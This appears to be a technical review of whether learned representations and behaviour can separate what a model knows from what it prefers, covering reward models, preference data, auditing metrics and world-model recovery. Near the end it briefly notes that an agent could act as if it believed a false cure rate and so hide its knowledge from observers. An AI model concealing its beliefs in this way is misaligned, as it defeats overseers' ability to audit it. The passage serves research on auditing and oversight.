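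The theorem assumes that *f* is smooth and invertible, that every combination of factors is possible, that every style factor has some chance of changing within a pair, and that the size of the content block is known. Training optimizes for a code that is the same for both members of each pair. The proof has two main steps.

1. The true content is the same in both members, so a perfect match is possible. Any code that does as well as possible must therefore also match across almost all pairs.
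2. Suppose such a code depended on a style factor. Then, somewhere in the space of factors, a small change in style would change the code. Because the functions are smooth, this would hold throughout a small region. Some pairs fall in that region with their styles changed, and their codes would differ, which contradicts the first step.

An encoder that gave every input the same code would also match across every pair, so training has to prevent this. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove the result for invertible encoders, which lose no information, and for ordinary encoders trained to spread their codes as evenly as possible. The second version resembles contrastive learning, a common way to train image models.

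The guarantee covers only the block that stays fixed, so the rest of the representation can still mix style with content. Suppose knowledge is the fixed block, and a model learns two codes, one equal to knowledge and the other equal to preference plus knowledge. Together they preserve all the information, and the first satisfies the theorem. Changing the second code while holding the first fixed changes only preference. But copying the second code from one answer to another doesn't reliably transfer preference. An answer with knowledge 1 and preference 0 has a second code of 1. Copied into an answer with knowledge 0, that code produces a preference of 1. An auditor who read only the second code would also be misled, because a high value could mean either strong preference or a lot of knowledge.

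Simulations with five content factors and five style factors support the positive half. The learned code predicted content almost perfectly, with *R*² (the share of variation explained) between 0.98 and 1.00. It predicted style with an *R*² of only 0.06 or 0.07 when all the factors were independent, but 0.80 when style depended on content. This is consistent with the theorem, because a code that contains only content still carries information about anything content influences. Similarly, a perfectly isolated knowledge code could reveal a good deal about preferences if knowledge influences them.

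To isolate knowledge, a developer would need pairs of answers that state the same facts in different tones. Ordinary preference pairs don't qualify, because the chosen and rejected answers may differ in both facts and tone. Isolating preferences would require pairs in which preference stays fixed and everything else can change, such as one person's choices on unrelated topics. A data set with many choices per person, such as PRISM, could supply these. But anything else that stays constant about a person, including expertise and dialect, would also end up in the preference block. Sparse shift autoencoders apply a related idea to pairs of language-model activations. As with iVAE, the proof assumes continuous observations, so it doesn't directly cover text.

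Suitable pairs are hard to make. In a test on computer-generated images of objects, von Kügelgen and colleagues compared changing the true colour factors with distorting the colours of the finished image. Pairs made by changing the factors produced a learned code that predicted the type of object perfectly, with a score of 1.00, while pairs made by distorting the image produced one that scored only 0.42. A language model asked to rewrite an answer in a friendlier tone also works on the finished text, and it may drop a caveat or change a fact.

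### Users who weigh the same features differently

Many personalised reward models assume that everyone judges answers by the same features and differs only in how much each feature matters. The reward for user *i* is then a weighted sum:

$$R_i(x,a) = \lambda_i \cdot \varphi(x,a)$$

where *φ* lists the shared features of answer *a* to prompt *x*, and *λᵢ* lists the user's weights. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks when a system can learn both efficiently from choices. The proposed condition is user diversity: the users' weights must together span every direction in which a change to the features could change the best answer.

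For example, suppose the two features are correctness and warmth, and every user gives correctness twice the weight of warmth. If a model overrates an answer's correctness by 1 and underrates its warmth by 2, the errors cancel for everyone (2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0), so users' choices can't reveal them. One user who weights the features equally is enough to expose the mistake, because that user's predicted reward is off by 1.

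Kang measures success by regret, the reward a user loses when the system's top-ranked answer isn't the best one. With enough diversity, the total regret of a simple learning method stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Without diversity, the total grows at least logarithmically for every method in a broad class. In a simulation with ten users and ten features, almost all the mistakes came early. That population passed a diversity check, so the simulation supports the claim that diversity is sufficient but doesn't test whether it is necessary.

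The necessity half is open to doubt. Kang assumes that the best answer beats the runner-up by at least a fixed margin under every reward function the model considers possible. Two reward functions with nearly identical scores must then recommend the same answer, but the lower bound relies on two such functions recommending different answers. Together with Kang's other assumptions, the margin appears to guarantee diversity, in which case the lower bound never applies.

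Also, the theorem is about choosing good answers, which is easier than recovering the features. Multiplying the features by any invertible matrix **M**, and every user's weights by the inverse of **M**'s transpose, leaves every reward unchanged. So even a perfectly diverse population doesn't determine the axes of the shared features, and a developer could serve every user well without having a coordinate that represents warmth.

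### When training ignores the user code

A latent user code is meant to capture such differences without a list of features. To see how often reward models ignore the code, Kim and Kim counted its active units, the numbers that vary noticeably between users. On the UltraFeedback data with four user types, the standard method had no active units at any of three training settings with either of two Llama models. It predicted about 57 per cent of choices correctly, the same as a reward model with no user code.

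The proposed remedy, swap-guided preference learning, pairs each user with an imaginary opposite who made the reverse choice every time. The encoder produces an average code for each user and a measure of its uncertainty. An extra training term pushes the average codes of each pair in opposite directions and keeps their uncertainties similar. The method also allows codes with more complex distributions and adjusts how much the code affects each user's rewards. On the four-type data, between 77 and 96 per cent of the units became active, and accuracy rose to about 62 per cent.

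A code can be active but barely improve accuracy. With two user types and the smaller Llama model, the standard method had 88 per cent of its units active at one setting, yet its accuracy was 62.4 per cent, compared with 62.3 per cent with no code. The swap-guided method reached 63.3 per cent. All these users were artificial, built from GPT-4's scores, so real people's preferences could be harder to encode.

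The remedy also doesn't separate preference from knowledge. Reversing all of a user's choices reverses every reason behind them, so the opposite of an expert who picks correct answers is someone who picks wrong ones. A code could therefore satisfy the mirror requirement perfectly and still mix expertise with taste. The requirement also doesn't determine what each direction in the code means, because opposite codes stay opposite when all the average codes are rotated.

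### When users choose the questions

User labels can mislead if users also decide what to ask. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other people and also prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to score technical answers higher for specialised questions, even though the preference comes from the experts. Statisticians call this confounding, where a hidden cause (here, expertise) affects both the question and the choice.

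Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give three conditions for inferring, from recorded choices, what people would choose if they saw other answers. The recorded choice must be the one the person would make for that pair, nothing unmeasured may influence both the texts people see and their preferences, and every combination of prompt and answers must have some chance of appearing. Under these conditions, if *P* is the probability that people choose *y* over *y′*, the reward for *y* minus the reward for *y′* is log[*P*/(1 − *P*)].

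No data set contains every possible text, so the researchers assume that a limited set of features determines the reward, and require every combination of those features to appear in the data. When every combination must appear separately for each kind of user, they call the requirement overlap. These conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and data from several environments might allow weaker ones.

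One experiment examined what happens when some combinations of qualities are rare. It used training sets built from UltraFeedback, in which the true reward was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. The correlation between the two qualities varied across training sets, and the reward models were then tested on new examples with either the same correlation or a negative one.

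| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar data hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. All the combinations were still possible, so unlimited data would have fixed it. The correlation of 0.63 in the full UltraFeedback collection is close to the one in the third row.

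In the HH-RLHF data set, the prompts judged for helpfulness differ from those judged for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) added artificial labels so that each pair of answers was also judged for the other goal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used this version in their second experiment and told the reward model which goal applied. When goal and prompt type always matched in training, as in the original data, all three designs they tried scored just under 55 per cent on mismatched examples, where chance is 50. A model trained this way can't predict how answers to the same prompt would be judged under a different preference, which is what a swap test checks.

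Adding mismatched examples to the training data helped every design. Computing one shared set of features and giving each goal its own scoring layer also helped. The best results came from also training the features so that a second network couldn't predict the goal from them. All three designs used the goal as a label, but real users seldom state their goals. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts to people at random and varying one feature of an answer at a time, which would also help meet the conditions of the auxiliary-variable theorems.

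### Agreement between training runs

Developers who don't have access to the true factors often train a model twice and check whether it learns the same representation. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this stability from correctness. A representation is statistically identifiable if all the best solutions to a training problem agree, and structurally identifiable if they match the real factors behind the data. Both definitions allow for a simple transformation, such as a rotation, and a small error *ε*.

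Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, since representations that are all close to the truth must be close to each other. The reverse isn't true. For example, ten reward models could all learn to score long answers highly and agree perfectly with each other, even though users wanted accurate answers.

Nelson and colleagues prove that the internal layers of many networks are nearly identifiable in the statistical sense, up to a rotation, reflection or shift. The main condition is that the network's outputs are the same in every run. If the later layers also preserve distances, the internal representations of any two inputs must be the same distance apart in every run, which fixes the shape of the whole set of representations. The error grows with how much the later layers stretch or squeeze distances.

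Showing that the agreed factors are the real ones takes more assumptions. The real factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the model must reconstruct the data perfectly, and the process that generates the data must itself roughly preserve distances. The last assumption is plausible for a white square sliding across a black image, where equal movements change equal numbers of pixels. It is hard to believe for knowledge and text, because changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, while adding an apology changes many words without changing any facts.

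The researchers also compared two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. After the best linear transformation, the average gap between their representations was 13 per cent of the representation's diameter. Only reordering the coordinates and flipping signs left a gap of 22 per cent. Applying ICA to each model first, to find matching axes without supervision, reduced this only to 20 per cent. The two representations matched fairly well as whole spaces but much less well along individual directions, which an auditor would want to label.

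ICA did better on a model trained on microscope images of cells, where biologists want to separate the effects of switching off a gene from differences between laboratory batches. The score for detecting that the gene *MTOR* had been switched off rose from 0.66 to 0.71 in unseen batches, where 0.5 is chance. Standard preprocessing accounted for more than half of that gain. The gain is useful, but a better score on one task doesn't establish that the new coordinates are the true biological factors.

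### High scores for entangled representations

When researchers know the true factors, as in a simulation, they can measure separation directly, but the measurements are less reliable than they look. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026, *Who Guards the Guardians?*) tested common metrics on representations they had built by hand, so they knew in advance which were entangled.

MCC, the score Khemakhem and colleagues used, is unreliable when the true factors are correlated. Suppose one learned coordinate is knowledge plus half of preference, and the other is preference plus half of knowledge. If knowledge and preference are uncorrelated and have equal variance, MCC is 0.89. At a correlation of 0.9, it rises to 0.99, although the coordinates are just as mixed. In both cases, raising the first coordinate by 1 while holding the second fixed raises knowledge by 1.33 and lowers preference by 0.67.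 Joshi and colleagues prove that, for entangled representations of this kind, MCC approaches 1 as the true factors become perfectly correlated.

A representation that had kept only one of ten independent factors also got a perfect MCC, because the score leaves out factors without a match. Even random numbers scored 0.83 when there were half as many coordinates as samples, since some coordinates will match the factors by luck. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable once there is more than one coordinate for every ten samples. A language model with 4,096 coordinates would need over 40,000 samples to stay within that limit. Khemakhem and colleagues' main simulation was well within it, with five coordinates and 40,000 observations.

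Correct representations can also get low scores. MCC fell to about 0.65 when each factor was spread over ten coordinates, even though all the information was recoverable. Another popular metric, DCI disentanglement, measures whether each coordinate helps to predict only one factor. Its score is lower for well-separated representations when the factors are correlated. Yet for one entangled representation, it rose from 0.42 to 0.80 as the researchers added coordinates.

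Joshi and colleagues didn't test trained networks, so we don't know how often these errors affect published results. They recommend reporting a random representation's score next to the real score, which would expose the noise problem. *R*² is least affected by noise and correlation, but it measures only whether the information is present. The rotated generator from the knowledge and preference example would get a perfect *R*², even though its preference dial changes knowledge.

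## Can choices reveal what an agent wants separately from what it knows?

In simulations, researchers can check a learned representation against the true factors. With people and many AI systems, they have only choices to work from, such as the answer someone picked or the action an agent took. A choice depends on both what the chooser wants and what the chooser knows, and choices alone can't separate the two. But if one is already known, choices can reveal a good deal about the other.

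### What comparisons leave open

The Bradley–Terry model predicts choices only from the difference between two answers' rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change its predictions, even if that amount varies between prompts. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore can't show whether both answers were good or both were bad. If a system also used the reward to decide when not to answer, the same cut-off would correspond to a different level of quality for each prompt.

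The assumed model of how people choose may also be wrong. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the choice probabilities and ask when any reward can reproduce them. A reward can do so if the winning and losing answers come independently from two sources, a good one and a bad one. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the good source and its probability under the bad source, which is the same form as an implicit reward. If a developer uses a large model as the good source and a small one as the bad source, this reward reflects every difference between the two models, including differences in knowledge.

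Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no reward fits exactly, training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, as measured by average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions. The average weights each pair of answers by how often it appears in the data, so two developers could ask the same people about different mixtures of pairs and end up with different rewards.

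People's limited attention is one reason to expect a poor fit. Someone comparing two answers in a hurry will notice fluency and length but may miss a subtle error. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of choosing one answer over the other as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta^*$$

where Δ* is the reward gap the person would see after thinking everything through, *β* is the attention the comparison gets, and *η* is a default tendency, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. If attention is the same for every comparison and there are no defaults, a Bradley–Terry model still recovers the right reward, up to scale.

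Uneven attention can reverse a ranking inferred from people's choices. In Xing's example, people thinking carefully would assign answers A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0. At one setting, they choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, A over C 60 per cent, and B over C 88 per cent, because C's faults are easy to see next to B and hard to see next to A. The majority chooses the better answer in every pair, yet a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons ranks B above A, because B's large win over C raises B's score.

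A more flexible reward model wouldn't solve this. Xing proves that comparisons can't separately identify reward, attention and default bias if the researcher only records choices and doesn't change how people make them. A 60 per cent preference for A over B corresponds to log-odds of about 0.4, which has many explanations:

- A is better by 0.4, and people pay full attention (*β* = 1).
- A is better by 4, but people pay little attention (*β* = 0.1).
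- A is worse by 1, and people pay full attention, but they have a default tendency of 1.4 towards A.

Any reward fits the choices if the defaults can take any value. Even without defaults, any reward that agrees with the majority on every pair fits, so the sizes of the gaps remain unknown. More labels don't resolve this ambiguity. Low attention also increases the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better, even when the other quantities are known. That number grows as 1/*β*², so a tenth of the attention requires a hundred times the labels.

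Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons (A against B, B against C, C against A) must sum to zero. The votes broke this rule by more than chance would explain, so no single reward can represent them. Uneven attention would produce such loops, but so would a mixture of voters with different tastes. Passing the loop test wouldn't prove that the reward is right either. If voters generally favor familiar formats, that bias adds a fixed amount to each answer's score, so the votes can still pass the test while the bias ends up in the reward. Kang's theorem requires diverse users, but that diversity wouldn't help if they all overlook the same errors.

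Disagreement is ambiguous too. If votes split evenly between two answers, everyone might be wavering, half the people might firmly prefer each answer, or everyone might have no preference and pick only because the form requires an answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference. Even when 70 per cent choose the first answer, up to 60 per cent of the responses could come from people with no preference.

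Saravanan and colleagues need two changes to the questionnaire to settle this fully. The first is to ask each person the same question twice, which shows how much disagreement is persistent, because people with firm views give the same answer both times even when they disagree with each other. The second is to let people abstain, which shows how many have no preference. They tested the method only on data simulated from their own model, which treats a person's two responses as independent once that person's views are fixed, but real people might remember their first response.

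### One policy, many planners and rewards

Reward learning from comparisons at least assumes that people lean towards what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what remains if we don't assume even that. They describe an agent by two parts. The reward *R* assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. The planner *p* turns a reward into a policy π, a rule that gives the agent's action in every state:

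$$p(R) = \pi$$

The planner is everything that turns an agent's reward (what it wants) into its policy (how it acts), including skill, biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the policy and tries to infer both the planner and the reward.

Their first theorem is that, for every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof is simply a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. So even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

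Take an agent that always gives patients medicine B instead of medicine A. Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions give three explanations that fit perfectly:

1. A rational planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for giving B and 0 for giving A.
2. An anti-rational planner always takes the action with the lowest reward, and the reward is −1 for giving B and 0 for giving A.
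3. A planner that ignores rewards always gives B, and the reward is 0 for everything.

The agent may want to give B, it may want to avoid giving B and fail every time, or it may give B by reflex. An assistant trying to help this agent would have to act very differently in each case. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward that fits the agent's behaviour makes the assistant's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

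Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help here, although it does in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. It helps there because researchers usually assume that the agent acts optimally, and optimal behaviour in enough environments fixes the reward up to scale and an added constant. But Armstrong and Mindermann already give the observer the agent's whole policy. A new environment only adds states to that policy, and the same three constructions fit the expanded policy.

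Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, seems a natural remedy, since an agent that fails perfectly at everything sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given description.

1. Any planner and reward that fit the policy also generate it, because a short extra instruction (run the planner on the reward) outputs the policy. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
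2. A short program can build each of the three explanations from the policy. All three are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction. So for any sensible account of a person's values, another account with exactly the opposite values fits equally well and is about as complex. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the three explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other contrived pairs would satisfy that requirement.

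The sign reversal is the strongest part of this argument because it works whatever the true explanation is. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the contrived ones, so Occam's razor would count against it. They note that such an account would have to specify the strength of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results also depend on the programming language. Occam's razor would favor the true explanation in a language designed to give it the shortest code, but the designer would already have to know that explanation.

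### The worse medicine

The planner combines an agent's knowledge with its reasoning, so we need a more detailed example to compare ignorance with indifference. Suppose medicine A cures 80 per cent of patients and medicine B cures 40 per cent, but A takes more effort to prepare. Let *w* be the value the agent places on a cure, *g* the increase in the cure rate it expects from A, and *t* the cost of the extra effort. The agent gives A only if

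$$w \times g > t$$

Three very different agents have the same product:

| Agent | Value of a cure (*w*) | Expected gain from A (*g*) | *w* × *g* | *w* × *g* after learning the true cure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Nearly indifferent | 0.125 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hostile and misinformed | −1 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.40 |

If the penalty for the extra effort is 0.1, all three give the worse medicine. If it falls below 0.05, all three switch to A. By varying the penalty, an observer could measure the product to any precision and still learn nothing about *w* or *g* separately.

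The observer can distinguish the agents by first telling them the true cure rates. With an effort penalty of 0.1 for giving A, only the misinformed agent switches to A. If the observer then removes the extra effort, the nearly indifferent agent also gives A, while the hostile one still gives B.

The experiment works because it changes what the agents know and leaves their values alone. It also relies on each agent believing the new figures and then choosing whatever it rates higher. Without that assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies again, and an agent that switches to A after seeing the figures could be hostile and bad at using accurate information.

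### Probability and utility in decision theory

Decision theorists met this problem long before anyone trained a reward model. In standard theory, a person weighs each possible state of the world by its probability, and the value of an act is

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(s,a)$$

where *u*(*s*, *a*) is the utility of act *a* if state *s* occurs. Only the products of probability and utility enter the sum. If utility can depend on the state, we can double a state's probability, halve its utilities and rescale, and every choice stays the same.

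For example, one person thinks rain has a 60 per cent chance and values money equally in any weather. Another thinks the chance is 50 per cent but values money one and a half times as much when it rains, perhaps because they would need it for taxi fares. A bet that pays *a* pounds if it rains and *b* pounds if it stays dry is worth 0.6*a* + 0.4*b* to the first person and 0.75*a* + 0.5*b* to the second. The second value is always 1.25 times the first, so the two people rank all such bets in the same order.

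Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, the classic method for deriving beliefs from choices, gives a unique probability by treating a prize as equally valuable in every state. Karni and Schmeidler's *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* drops that condition within Savage's framework, and the probabilities are no longer unique.

Extra axioms can make the probabilities inferred from choices unique again, but those probabilities then depend partly on the axioms. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000) compares two systems for state-dependent preferences. The first depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability and doesn't guarantee a unique result. The second guarantees a unique probability, but it can differ from the one an older classic theorem gives, even for a person whose preferences don't seem to depend on the state. When the two differ, at most one can be the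 person's actual belief.

### Competence, shared assumptions and internals

People do judge one another's motives, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions can't come from observation alone, but a modest set of them might be enough to infer the rest from data. For example, assuming that people seldom work directly against their own goals would exclude the anti-rational planner.

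Whether a reward can be identified from people's choices can depend on what we assume about how they choose. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied choices between short clips of an agent's behaviour in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. In one example, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because it ends before the crash, but most people would probably prefer the second.

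Knox and colleagues instead assume that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. They prove that unlimited choices made this way are enough to identify a reward with the same best behaviour as the true one. Choices based on total reward can fail to do this, for instance when each clip shows only one step. The regret model also predicted people's preferences better than the total-reward model in a simple grid-based task. However, it assumes that people can recognise good decisions, so inferring what they want depends on an assumption about what they know.

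An observer can also establish what an agent knows first, and use that to infer what it wants. If an agent gives the better medicine whenever someone pays it per cure, it knows which medicine is better, so ignorance is a poor explanation when it gives the worse one for a flat fee. This inference assumes that the agent's knowledge carries over to the second task. And if the agent gives the worse medicine even when paid per cure, the observer can't tell whether it was unable to do better or wasn't trying.

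Access to an agent's internals can help distinguish what it wants from what it believes when its behaviour doesn't. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She might want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his manner, that he has the four tens. Her goals and beliefs are opposite in the two cases, but in this hand both lead her to call.

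Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, and the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. A reader could tell from either program what Alice wants, provided the variables mean what their names suggest. A trained network's variables have no names, so a researcher would first have to establish what they represent.

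### What choices reveal about beliefs when the goal is known

Even when observers know an agent's goal, they can't fully determine its beliefs from its choices. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what observers can infer about an AI's choices in a new environment. They assume that the AI has a causal model of the world and takes the decision the model predicts will give the highest utility. They also assume that observers can see the utility, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the AI's training environment.

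In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. In training, treatment 1 makes 60 per cent of patients healthy and treatment 0 makes 40 per cent healthy. Blood pressure also affects health, and 40 per cent of patients have a particular level. The AI then moves to a clinic where a second drug brings every patient to that level.

Some of what happens there follows from the training data. The patients who already had that blood pressure all became healthy on treatment 1, and half of them did on treatment 0. They make up 40 per cent of patients, so treatment 1 will help at least 40 per cent of everyone and treatment 0 at least 20 per cent. But the data don't show how the other 60 per cent would respond after the drug changed their blood pressure. The AI could believe that any share of them would recover on either treatment:

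| | Lowest success rate the AI could expect | Highest success rate the AI could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 40% | 100% |
| Treatment 0 | 20% | 80% |

The AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage could therefore lie anywhere between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that match everything in the training data. One predicts success rates of 80 per cent for treatment 1 and 20 per cent for treatment 0, while the other predicts 40 per cent for treatment 1 and 80 per cent for treatment 0. They lead to opposite choices, and no amount of watching the AI in the original environment would show which one it has.

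In this setting, an observer can rule out a decision only when its best case is worse than another decision's worst case. If observers know that something about blood pressure will change but not how, the range from worst to best case runs from −1 to 1, and they can't rule out any decision. Observing the AI in several environments where its model is correct can narrow these ranges. This result differs from Armstrong and Mindermann's because here the observer knows the goal and that the planner is rational.

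Some of an AI's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour, even in the original environment. Suppose an AI considers a decision fair to someone if, according to its own model, the outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with the AI believing its decisions are perfectly fair. In their set-up, utility runs from 0 to 1, and the possible values of the AI's perceived unfairness always span a range of width 1. An auditor who checks only decisions and results therefore can't tell whether the AI believes it is being fair.

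These results all depend on observing the AI's true utility. If the AI has learned a substitute goal and we don't know how it relates to the intended one, we cannot predict its choices in the new clinic at all. Knowing a partial link between the two goals narrows the possibilities a little. Suppose the AI counts as healthy at least 90 per cent of the patients who are healthy by the intended measure. The advantage of treatment 1, judged by the AI's own goal, then lies between −0.64 and 0.82, compared with −0.4 and 0.8 when the goal was fully known.

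### Recovering knowledge by choosing the goal

An observer who can set the agent's goals can learn much more than one who only knows them. *General agents contain world models* describes a triangle of environment, goal and policy. Planning derives a policy from the environment and the goal, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal from the policy and the environment. The paper's theorem recovers the environment from the policy and the goal.

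In the theorem, a goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must achieve every goal with at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible probability, so if *δ* = 0.1, it must reach at least 90 per cent of the best success rate. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them must stay fixed. The agent sees the full state and doesn't act randomly.

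To see how the proof works, suppose a medicine cures 70 per cent of patients, and an observer wants to know whether the agent knows this. The agent must treat ten patients in a row with the medicine. Its first action commits it to a goal, either curing at most *r* patients or curing more than *r*. It can't influence how many recover, so it does best by committing to the more likely outcome.

The observer repeats this for every *r* from 0 to 10. When *r* is 6, there is a 35 per cent chance that at most six patients recover, so a competent agent chooses "more than six". When *r* is 7, there is a 62 per cent chance that at most seven recover, so the agent switches to "at most seven". From the switch at 7, the observer can infer that the agent believes the cure rate is about 0.7. This works whether or not the agent would care about cures if left to itself, because the observer supplied the goal.

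An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, and the theorem limits the resulting error. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a certain outcome, the recovered estimate *P̂* satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With *P* = 0.7, *δ* = 0.1 and sequences of up to 101 subgoals, the error is at most about 0.07. But the relative error can be large for rare events, so even a capable agent may know little about them.

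How much an agent's behaviour reveals depends heavily on the length of its goals. The paper's second theorem shows that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve in the next step, its behaviour reveals nothing about any of these probabilities. The same policy could be optimal whether a given probability is 0, 1 or anything in between.

In an experiment, agents learned by randomly exploring an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. They failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, yet the algorithm still recovered the environment with a small average error. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* was the longest goal that the agents could handle well on average. This suggests that the algorithm needs only an agent that performs well on average, at least in a small environment that the agent can fully observe.

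*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that act randomly and agents that can't see everything. For random agents, *δ* must be below one half, because an agent that didn't know the cure rate could toss a coin between the two medicine goals and succeed half the time, which is at least half the best possible success rate. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

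A developer with a swappable preference module could try something similar by attaching modules with known goals to the same generator and watching how its choices change. This would probe the generator's knowledge without first finding out what it prefers by default. However, the system would have to pursue each goal competently, and the theorem does not guarantee that a language model would.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the recovered model to plan, only that its policy contains the information. A variant comes closer to recovering the agent's own beliefs. It assumes that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own world model, even if it is false, and the same algorithm then recovers that model.

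Both versions still assume that the agent is trying to achieve the goals it receives. An agent that always chose the less likely outcome would switch in the opposite direction at the same point, so an observer could still infer the cure rate. But if an agent knew that the cure rate was 0.7 and acted as though it were 0.3, its choices would match those of an agent that believed it was 0.3.

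## Can an aligned model be written as a generator and a preference?

Developers of language models can examine more than a model's choices, because they usually keep a copy of the model from before preference training. If this copy, the generator, represents what the system knows, comparing it with the tuned model might show what training made the system want. A simple formula expresses any tuned model as its generator combined with a reward, but the formula works equally well when the two models differ only in knowledge.

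### The solution to training with a penalty

RLHF makes high-scoring answers more likely and penalises the model for drifting from the generator. For a prompt *x*, let *p*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the generator gives answer *y*, let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the reward for that answer, and let *q*(*y*|*x*) be the answer's probability under any candidate for the tuned model. Training looks for the *q* that maximises

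$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y q(y\mid x)\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between *q* and *p*. The positive number *β* sets how much reward a given amount of drift costs. The best candidate is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

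This operation, called a tilt, multiplies each of the generator's probabilities by the exponential of the scaled reward, then divides by *Z*(*x*) so that the results add up to 1.

Suppose the generator is equally likely to give a polite answer and a blunt one, and the rewards are 1 and 0. With *β* = 1, the tilt multiplies the polite answer's probability by about 2.72 and the blunt answer's by 1. After rescaling, the polite answer's probability is 73 per cent. With a stronger penalty, *β* = 5, it is only 55 per cent, and with a weaker one, *β* = 0.5, it is 88 per cent.

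*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives a short proof. Writing *r* as *β* log exp(*r*/*β*) and merging it with the penalty turns the objective into

$$J(q) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first term doesn't depend on *q*. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when *q* = *π*, so *π* is the one best solution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's whole sequence of states, not just single answers.

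### Preferences as evidence

The formula looks like Bayes' rule, which multiplies prior probabilities by the strength of new evidence and rescales the result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat it as an actual Bayesian update, with the generator as the prior, exp(*r*/*β*) as the strength of the evidence, and the tuned model as the updated belief.

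This reading explains why the penalty matters. Without it, the best policy would give the single highest-scoring answer every time, even if many other answers were nearly as good. The reading also covers strict rules. To stop a model from swearing, a developer can set the evidence to 0 for answers that contain a swear word and 1 for all others. The remaining answers then keep their relative probabilities.

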